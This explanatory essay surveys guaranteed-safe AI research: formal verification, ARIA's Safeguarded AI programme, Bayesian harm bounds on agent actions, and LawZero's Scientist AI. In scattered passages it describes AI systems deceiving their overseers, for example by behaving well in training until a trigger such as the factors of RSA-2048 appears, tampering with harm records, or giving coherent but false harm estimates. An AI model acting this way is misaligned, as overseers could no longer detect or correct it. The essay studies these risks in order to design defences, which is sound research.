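The same critic found it frustrating that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together make a significant difference, especially if they protect infrastructure that a hostile AI or person might attack.

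### Are physical systems too hard?

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann proposes an over-approximation instead. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a program could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, the virus can't infect anyone. The program would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't have to simulate a body.

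This calculation is much smaller, but Ammann acknowledges that it is still beyond current science. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied that he had a simpler scheme in mind, in which a biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe and the machine would make only those. The proof would then only have to show that nobody can bypass the list, which is a problem about hardware and software. The board could still be wrong about the biology of a sequence, and the proof isn't meant to catch such errors.

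Software is easier to verify because its rules are exact, but some properties are still hard to prove. In the comments on Dickson's post, one programmer explained that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program won't set off an unknown bug in someone else's database server on the internet. The server's owner may not know about the bug either, so nobody can write the specification.

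### How far ahead can a guarantee reach?

Dickson expects any guarantees about physical systems to be rough and to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system renews them. In the black-box simplex architecture, for example, a verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks whether a simple backup controller could still recover. The water heater works this way, and its backup is to switch off.

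This is a good answer when a safe fallback exists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't simply shut down while moving, so its backup would have to bring it safely to a stop. Some actions have no fallback. If an AI publishes dangerous instructions, no backup controller can make people forget them.

### Would the world model have to be as capable as the AI?

Another objection, common on AI safety forums, is that a useful world model would have to be as capable as the AI it is meant to check. If the AI designs a drug that no scientist would have thought of, the model has to predict what the drug will do. Building the model would then be as hard, and perhaps as dangerous, as building the AI.

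Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and they doubt that such a model could also be readable. But they reply that describing a domain can be much easier than acting well in it, as in chess. They also argue that if an AI can carry out a complicated plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model it.

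The last argument shows at most that an accurate model could exist, and that model could still be unreadable or arrive too late. Over-approximating people's behavior avoids the need to predict it, but if the model allowed a person to do anything, the verifier would reject nearly every plan that involves talking to them.

Ammann suggests limiting what an AI can communicate by having the verifier require a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information, so it could not hide a message in its wording. This would work for some mathematical and engineering problems, but most useful questions have many good answers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a verified general-purpose assistant than against a heater controller.

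### Networks that tools can verify

Researchers can also prove properties of a network itself. Suppose a tiny network sets the heater's power to max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), where x is how many degrees the water is below its target. An engineer wants to prove that the power never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2.

A quick method finds the range of each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This range is sound but too wide to prove the claim, so the verification tool splits the problem into two cases at x = 1. If x is 1 or less, the second term is zero and the power is x. If x is above 1, the power is x − (x − 1), which equals 1. The claim holds in both cases.

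Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. In practice, tools rule out most cases by calculating tighter ranges and split only where they have to.

The classic test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Researchers trained the networks to replace a table of advice that took up about 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. In 2017, a team at Stanford proved that most of them never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching and within a certain range of distances. The proof doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they move. Another team had already modelled that motion for a related system, proved conditions under which its advice would keep two aircraft apart,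 and found cases where the advice didn't meet those conditions.

Teams now enter their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. The 2026 problems included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that is among the largest networks in the competition. It has about 138 million weights, 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the claims about image classifiers are usually much narrower. A typical one is that slight changes to one particular picture won't change its label.

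Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for these tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to verify outputs instead. Hatfield-Dodds also warns that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the trouble this causes in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so judges could count one tool's proof of a claim and another's refutation of it as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, it still earns full points but no longer counts against a tool that proved the claim. Borderline cases can also depend on the software that runs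 the network, so a proof about a network applies to a mathematical model of it.

### Proofs that Lean can check

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties. In 2026, AI systems supplied some of their proofs of famous conjectures in a form that the proof checker Lean can read. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, so the AI can find a proof by any method, including guesswork.

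To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and shows that their sum is 2(a + b). The proof assistant Lean checks that the two expressions are equal and that the second matches the definition of "even". A proof of a major conjecture may have hundreds of thousands of such steps, but checking each one requires no more insight than this.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard even when checking it is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people only have to trust the checker and don't have to understand the proof or the AI that found it. A checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. Lean's core is longer, but programmers have written independent checkers that can confirm its results.

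Omohundro wants to use the same arrangement for AI in general. An AI would have to submit a proof with every proposed action, and a simple gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. Mathematics is the easiest case because a theorem doesn't depend on how thermometers, viruses or people behave. It is true in every possible world, so in the terms of the 2024 proposal it needs no world model.

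This division between hand-coding and learning succeeded. People wrote the rules of inference, which are few and have no exceptions, unlike Cyc's rules about daughters and barns. The network learned how to find a proof, which nobody could write by hand.

People still have to check what the AI has proved. Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0, for instance, so a theorem about ratios may not mean what a reader expects when a denominator is zero. For a famous conjecture, the statement and its definitions are usually short enough for experts to check closely. But a specification for a large program could run to thousands of lines, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof worthless.

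### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that a gatekeeper could make frontier AI safe to use in places like power grids, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for ten teams to prepare applications, with £8.4 million to follow. It also planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning.

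In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought commercial models would soon have most of the skills the programme had meant to fund. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

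According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped the second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-phase projects would continue. The original plan had assumed that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA concluded was false. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

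Software is a sensible place to start, because proofs have already worked there. The usual example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers finished proving it correct in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. An American military research programme later used it in real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and Ammann reports that it withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. She expects AI to greatly reduce the work such proofs require. Dalrymple favoured starting with a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

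ARIA's list shows that it has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, 15 of which were still active in August 2026. The projects are meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. The start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. But in Ammann's plan of May 2026, the common language and the main software are still goals.

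By October, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, including ones on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android phones. Under the terms of the call, as described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams that build verified software get £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and a separate team tries to break into everything they make.

In the discussion of Ammann's earlier post, the critic from the workshop had called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the idea was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would test it. The cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can help produce software that withstands expert attack. ARIA cancelled the next phase of its work on whether a gatekeeper can control an AI that acts in the physical world, and the cybersecurity projects won't settle that question. The programme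 is due to end in late 2027.

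## What can be proved when the learner is Bayesian?

The verifier for the water heater relies on four lines that engineers measured and wrote down. Nobody can write such lines for most of what a general-purpose learner might do, and several theories of the world fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove limits on the risk of an action even when nobody knows which theory is right.

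They compare the problem to a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates can hide a correct minority. If nine members put the chance of harm at zero and the correct one puts it at 50%, the average is only 5%. The highest estimate is a safe guide because it can't be lower than the correct one. But a committee large enough to include the correct theory will probably also include some members with far-fetched theories. The question is how implausible a theory must become before the learner can safely ignore it.

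Each theory is a hypothesis that also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The list of theories can be infinite, but the true one must be on it and have a prior above zero.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

If the observations are independent draws from one source, the true theory's posterior tends to 1. From some point on, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The result doesn't give the amount of data this takes. It also doesn't cover an agent whose actions change what it sees next, so Bengio and colleagues prove a second result for data that depend on the past.

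The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Suppose the cups in the kitchen are tough, and the Bayesian robot gave that hypothesis a prior of 0.2, so W starts at 5. If the next cup breaks, which has probability 0.1, the posterior for "tough" falls to 0.032 and W rises to 31. If it survives, which has probability 0.9, the posterior rises to 0.47 and W falls to 2.11. The expected value of W after the next cup is therefore 0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 2.11 = 5, the same as its starting value.

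This is no accident. Let w_j be theory j's current posterior and P_j(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, with a star for the true theory. By Bayes' rule, the new W is Σ_j w_j P_j(z) / (w* P*(z)). Its average over everything that might happen is

Σ_z P*(z) × Σ_j w_j P_j(z) / (w* P*(z)) = (1 / w*) × Σ_j w_j Σ_z P_j(z) = 1 / w*.

P*(z) cancels, and the remaining sums equal 1 because they add up whole sets of probabilities. (If the true theory rules out some observations, the average can fall, but it can't rise.)

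Ville's inequality is a theorem about quantities that are never negative and never rise on average. Such a quantity has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a share had more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, investors could profit on average by buying it and selling at that point, so the price would have to rise on average.

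W therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. The 5% applies to the robot's whole working life and doesn't build up from one decision to the next. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior.

### Two limits on harm

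Let h_i be the chance of harm that theory i predicts. The true chance, h*, equals w* h* / w*. Replacing the top of this fraction with the largest product for any theory, and the bottom with its guaranteed minimum, gives the weaker limit:

h* ≤ max over i of (w_i × h_i) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the divisor is 0.005. To certify that the chance of harm is below 1%, a designer has to show that every theory's posterior times its predicted chance of harm is below 0.00005. This is so strict that a theory with a posterior of only 0.001 blocks the action if it predicts a 5% chance of harm.

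The stronger limit ignores theories that have become implausible enough. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and puts the nth in the plausible set if

w_n ≥ α × (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n).

The sum never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set. The true chance of harm is then at most the highest chance predicted by any theory in the set. The table gives an invented example with α = 0.0049, just under the limit of 0.005.

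| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product | In the plausible set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| C | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.00036 | Yes |
| D | 0.008 | 0.6% | 0.000048 | Yes |
| E | 0.002 | 90% | 0.0018 | No |

The weaker limit is 200 × 0.0018, or 36%, while the stronger one is 0.6%. The action would pass a 1% cutoff only under the stronger limit. But computing the stronger limit requires finding every theory in the set, which Bengio and colleagues consider much harder than approximating the posterior.

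Both limits depend on the true theory's prior, which the designer doesn't know. Under the Solomonoff prior, a true theory 30 bits long has a prior of about one in a billion. The multiplier is then about 20 billion, and the plausible set has to include theories with a posterior of one in 20 billion.

More data will not remove every alarming theory either. A theory could match the true one except in predicting that one untried button is lethal. Until somebody presses the button, both theories fit the data equally well. If the exception adds seven bits to the theory's description, its posterior stays at 1/128 of the true theory's, or nearly 0.008 times as large, and the guardrail in the table would block the button forever. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

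### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these limits on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a point. The payout is the number of points plus random noise. The machine explodes and the game ends if the payout exceeds a threshold set near the best lever's average payout, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The agent initially considers all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and can pull up to 25 times. A guardrail blocks any pull whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a cutoff.

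The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail based on the posterior predictive prevented every explosion when the cutoff was strict, but allowed many when it was loose. The guardrail based on the plausible set blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. For values in between, it did about as well as the posterior predictive guardrail.

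The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. A 95% guarantee needs α below 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies mainly at small values of α, where the guardrail is most conservative. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires, but it usually underestimated the risk of levers with a 50% chance of exploding.

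The game is also an unusually favourable test, because the truth is always one of the 1,024 lists, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, and an explosion is unmistakable.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of what can happen when the true theory is not among those the learner considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, heads or tails will typically lead by about 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. The learner becomes almost certain of one false theory, later almost certain of the other, and keeps switching forever.

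More often, the posterior settles on whichever theory predicts best, as the kitchen robot settled on "middling" when half the cups fell on a rug. But the theory that best predicts everyday observations may be wrong about a rare danger. Suppose two false theories start out equally probable, and the first has a loss 0.01 bits lower per observation. After 1,000 observations, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to one, and the second theory drops out of the plausible set in the table. If the second theory alone was right about the danger, the guardrail will now miss it.

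On any data, a Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most log₂(1/prior) bits, which is 10 bits for a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024. This is a good guarantee for a forecaster whose typical performance matters. It doesn't require the truth to have any prior probability, but according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the existing results about how well such an ideal learner acts do. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) proves that, for some sets of hypotheses, only a non-Bayesian predictor can keep up with the best hypothesis whatever the data.

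Bayesian inference can also go wrong in ordinary statistics. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes regressions that assume all data points are equally noisy when some are noisier than others. The posterior then favours needlessly complicated models, even with plenty of data. The paper proposes raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. This is the opposite of a cold posterior, so no single adjustment makes Bayesian learning robust.

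### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to avoid assuming that one precise hypothesis is true. A hypothesis can instead be a set of possibilities with no probabilities assigned among them, and the real world only has to fall somewhere in the set. For example, the set might include every possibility in which cups survive falls on a rug, whatever happens on other floors. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty when nobody has grounds for choosing a probability.

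An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value. Suppose a robot can carry a tray of cups quickly, which earns 10 points if nothing breaks and loses 20 if something does, or slowly, which earns 2 points for certain. The chance of a breakage is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. A Bayesian robot that spreads its belief evenly over this range expects 2.5 points from hurrying, so it hurries. An infra-Bayesian robot goes slowly, because hurrying has an expected value of −2 points if the chance of a breakage is 0.4. The water heater's verifier uses its ranges in much the same way.

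An infra-Bayesian agent must learn more carefully than a Bayesian one, because the worst case over everything it once thought possible may differ from the worst case over what remains after an observation. If it forgot the excluded cases, it might abandon a good plan halfway through. It avoids this by valuing each possibility as λ × (expected reward) + b, where b is a constant. When an observation rules something out, the agent adds the reward it would have received there to b.

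Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, a proof of concept for simple problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case shortfall from the best policy was smaller than that of classical agents. It also chose well in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on an accurate prediction of the agent's choice. In richer settings, wide sets could make the agent too cautious to be useful, and narrow sets could still leave out the truth.

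### Hypotheses that manipulate the forecast

Another response to misspecification is to use a prior, such as Solomonoff's, that is so broad it can hardly leave out the truth. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that such a prior would contain manipulative hypotheses.

His argument begins with a short program that simulates a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings realise that predictors elsewhere use this prior, and that whatever appears at an easily described place in their universe counts as a hypothesis. To influence such a predictor, they write accurate forecasts there until an important decision depends on one, and then write a false forecast.

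The honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of our universe and the location of the predictor's camera in it. The manipulative hypothesis describes only its own universe and a conspicuous place to read from, and beings in that universe work out which camera matters. If this saves 10 bits, the manipulative hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. It keeps that lead as long as both forecast equally well. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't rule out a disastrous forecast, since a single one adds at most 2 to the total squared error.

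Nobody knows how long either program would be, and their lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Since the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, any real system would have to use a substitute. A designer could choose one that penalises slow programs, which would count heavily against those that simulate a universe. The argument is a good reason not to assume that Solomonoff induction is safe, but weak evidence about any system people can build.

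*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related danger that can arise without a strange prior. Suppose someone asks a model to predict the text of a complete solution to AI alignment published a year from now. The model may assign the highest probability to the author being a deceptive AI, and so output what that AI would write to manipulate its readers.

### Imitating a person cautiously

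A manipulative hypothesis must disagree with the truth when it attacks, so a learner that acts only when its plausible hypotheses agree has some protection. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to a system that learns to imitate a particular person. Bengio and colleagues adapted their set of plausible hypotheses from this work.

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks the person the remaining 20% of the time. If the plausible models include the true one, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the person would be to take it.

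The researchers simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the agent's taste. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped suiting them. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

The theorems are much less reassuring than the simulation. One limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help. If all the models in the simulation start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in a run. Another theorem shows that events the person would almost never cause stay unlikely under the imitator. With ten equally likely models, two possible actions and α = 0.01, it limits the risk on the first step only for events the person would cause with a probability below about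 10⁻³⁴⁵. So the theorems show that cautious imitation can work in principle, but they don't give usable safety margins. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that it is often unrealistic to assume the set of models includes a perfect model of the person.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the result but doubted that it would carry over to neural networks. The Bayesian imitator keeps many models, and the true one has a veto, whereas SGD is a local search that ends with a single network. That network might be deceptive, behaving well in training so that it can pursue another goal later, and the existence of a correct network elsewhere in the space would not help. Further training runs may not provide the veto, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike.

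Another researcher replied that any learner that needs only a reasonable amount of data must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense. The researcher also proposed training a network on simulated worlds drawn from a simple prior and rewarding it for abstaining when it is unsure. If the real world resembles another draw from that prior, the network can't tell real use from training. It therefore can't behave well in training and misbehave only in real use, which makes testing informative. After 3,000 simulated worlds without a failure, a tester could be 95% confident that the network fails in fewer than about one world in 1,000.

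Hubinger answered that a competitive system would need real text or contact with the world, which would give it clues about whether it was still in training. It could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, so no tester could set off the bad behaviour in advance. By the end, both thought the main difficulty was the assumption that the real world resembles a draw from the prior. Even if SGD resembles Bayesian sampling, as Mingard and colleagues found on simple tasks, it doesn't give the true model a veto.

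### A posterior or several networks?

An ensemble of networks can represent more than one theory with little computation. In another online debate, a critic asked what Bengio's plan for a Bayesian posterior would add. Suppose a network learns to distinguish two types of tank using photographs in which one type always appears by day and the other by night. It may learn to detect daylight instead. With the network's implicit prior, most of the posterior will probably fall on theories that make the same mistake. If a different prior would avoid the mistake, engineers could build that preference into ordinary training.

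A defender of the plan agreed that a large enough ensemble should behave like a posterior with the same prior. But in practice, networks often give far too much weight to one of several patterns that fit the data, and ensembles of about five networks seem to help little. A Bayesian learner might cover the alternatives with less computation, it might be easier to prove things about, or it might have a prior that people can read. The critic thought readable hypotheses would be valuable, but that researchers could pursue them without Bayesian methods.

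The critic seems right that calling a learner Bayesian doesn't fix a bad prior. But the number of networks matters a great deal for the harm bounds. Five independent draws from a posterior have only about a 2.5% chance of including a theory whose posterior is 0.005. A 95% chance would take about 600 draws, and networks trained in similar ways are not fully independent.

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes to search directly for plausible theories in which an action causes harm, using a network trained by amortised inference to generate them. The advantage over waiting for such a theory to turn up in an ensemble depends on how good the network is. If the network generates an implausible theory, the guardrail only becomes more cautious, but if it misses a plausible one, the guardrail may approve a disastrous action. Taking more samples won't reveal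 the missing theory, because the network almost never generates it. Bengio suggests adding a separate, more exploratory search and making sure that the network covers the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too.

### What counts as harm?

The theorems treat harm as a yes-or-no fact to which every theory assigns a probability. Bengio doesn't want people to define harm by labelling examples, because a learner could fit the labels without understanding what harm means. He would describe it in ordinary language and have the learner consider every plausible interpretation. Ambiguity then leads to caution, although one very broad interpretation could block almost every action.

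Data can favour one interpretation over another only if the two predict different observations. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm occurred with one in which it means that somebody recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data don't change their relative odds. If an AI tampers with the records, the data favour the second theory over the first. The human simulator in the vault example raises the same problem.

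The plausible set offers a partial defence. If α is small enough, both theories will probably stay in the set until the records first fail. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm, but the protection may be gone if that attempt succeeds.

### Looking for contradictions

Although we can't compare a large model's probabilities with the exact posterior, we can check whether they contradict each other, which, like the martingale test, doesn't require knowing the right answer. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them, exactly when there is no Dutch book, a combination of bets against them that guarantees a profit.

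In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for Dutch books in forecasts of share prices. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall in a band just below zero, 0.3833 for the band just above, and 0.8167 for either. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so someone who bets a third of a unit on each band, and a third against the two combined, gains 0.011 units whatever happens.

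The researchers tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 units for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, though accuracy varied much less. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer every time in 95% of cases, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. When the researchers asked it all 14 questions about a share at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, made the contradictions up to about ten times larger.

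Combining models can create new contradictions. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), the probabilities that separate models gave to different parties winning the 2026 New York governor's election added up to 1.34.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier tested whether contradictions reveal inaccuracy. One of their ten checks requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. On questions from prediction markets, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. Other checks were much less informative, and a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of them. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks.

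*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction and reduced the error by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but increased the error by 4%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast did best, reducing the error by 9.3%, although it left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistency. Fully consistent sets of forecasts can therefore differ in accuracy, and a set with some remaining inconsistency can be more accurate than they are.

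A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, so failing these tests is informative. Passing them is weaker evidence, because coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The evidence is even weaker if developers train on the tests. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several kinds of training that make models more coherent, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the tests without forecasting better.

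Coherence is not evidence of good intentions either. An AI that wanted approval for a dangerous plan could put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the chance of no harm at 99.9%, then answer every related question consistently. No set of bets would reveal the deception, even if the true chance of harm was 50%. The argument for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, therefore depends on how its developers would train it, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains.

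## Would a predictor trained towards the Bayesian posterior be safe?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, which is probably the most developed plan for a general-purpose learner based on inference. The system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals for what people do with the answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio attributes the hidden goals of current models to two stages of training, in which they first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn by reinforcement to produce whatever earns a reward.

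Bengio's first version, from early 2025, kept the division he had proposed with Hu between a world model, which would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which would use them to answer questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that gives them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading argument from the generator does little harm if the estimator gives its steps low probabilities.

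LawZero calls these parts the explainer and the predictor in its 2026 version. The predictor's weights, rather than a separate world model, hold what the system has learned about the world, and the explainer puts some of that knowledge into words.

### One query, step by step

LawZero would first rewrite the training text so that nearly every sentence becomes a record of who said it, where and when. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the example of a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved results would appear as plain facts.

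The predictor then has to explain why people made each claim. By Bayes' rule, a claim is evidence only if people are more likely to make it when it is true. If a careful laboratory is ten times as likely to report a result when the result is real, its report multiplies the odds by ten. But a thousand copies of a flat-earth FAQ leave the odds unchanged if flat-earthers would publish the same FAQ whatever the shape of the Earth.

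The predictor is a neural network that estimates a statement's posterior probability given some context. The explainer proposes latent statements, which nobody has directly observed but which might explain the data. Whenever a source makes a claim, the explainer must include the claim itself among these statements. The predictor must therefore estimate the probability that the claim is true, even in fields such as history, where the data consist almost entirely of claims.

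LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Suppose the explainer proposes that step Y works as intended, and the predictor gives this a probability of 0.6. The predictor gives the user a 0.9 chance of success if step Y works and 0.025 if it doesn't. The statement's probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55, which matches LawZero's figure. A real system would average over several sets of latent statements, or use the network's direct estimate.

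Before the system releases this answer, its guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the chance of harm if the user sees the 55% and if the user gets no answer. LawZero puts the chance of harm after release at 30%. If the chance without an answer is 1%, releasing it raises the odds of harm from 1/99 to 3/7, a factor of about 42. The guardrail takes the natural logarithm of this factor, about 3.7. If the result reaches a chosen threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer and the user gets only a symbol that means "no prediction".

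With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, but release one that raises it from 40% to 50%, so a designer would probably want to limit the absolute increase as well. The rule also assumes that giving no answer is safe, which may be false if a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

### A language in place of an ontology

Scientist AI's variables are true-or-false statements. It can use any statement that people could express in words, mathematics or code, rather than relying on a given list of what exists. Its hypotheses are causal models that connect these statements, and shorter models get more prior weight. If physicists discovered a new particle, the system could describe it in new sentences, whereas Cyc's staff would have had to write new axioms.

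The rewriting step still depends on people's choices, because someone has to decide which sentences count as facts. LawZero's examples don't settle this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, but treats scientific theories that people have communicated as claims. This matters because the predictor takes facts as given but can doubt claims.

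LawZero gives requirements for the rewriting step, such as attributing a sentence to its source by default, but no algorithm. It also requires a training objective that is minimized only at the exact posterior, but doesn't commit to a particular one. Bengio agrees that existing language models could label the text for an early prototype, with some human oversight, but the models' mistakes would then enter the data.

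### Training without a stake in the future

A predictor could learn to make its own forecasts come true if its training rewarded forecasts that came true after release. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then loses on purpose. Bengio says earlier proposals for AI oracles had this flaw. An oracle trained to make accurate forecasts far into the future could benefit from making the world easier to predict.

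LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training. Engineers may penalise the predictor for misjudging what an answer would cause, but never reward or penalise it for what its answers actually cause. They can't use reinforcement learning from real outcomes, or release several versions and keep the one that does best. They can add the observed effects of an answer only to the dataset for a later training run. This rule would be demanding for companies, which normally choose between models partly by how well they work for customers.

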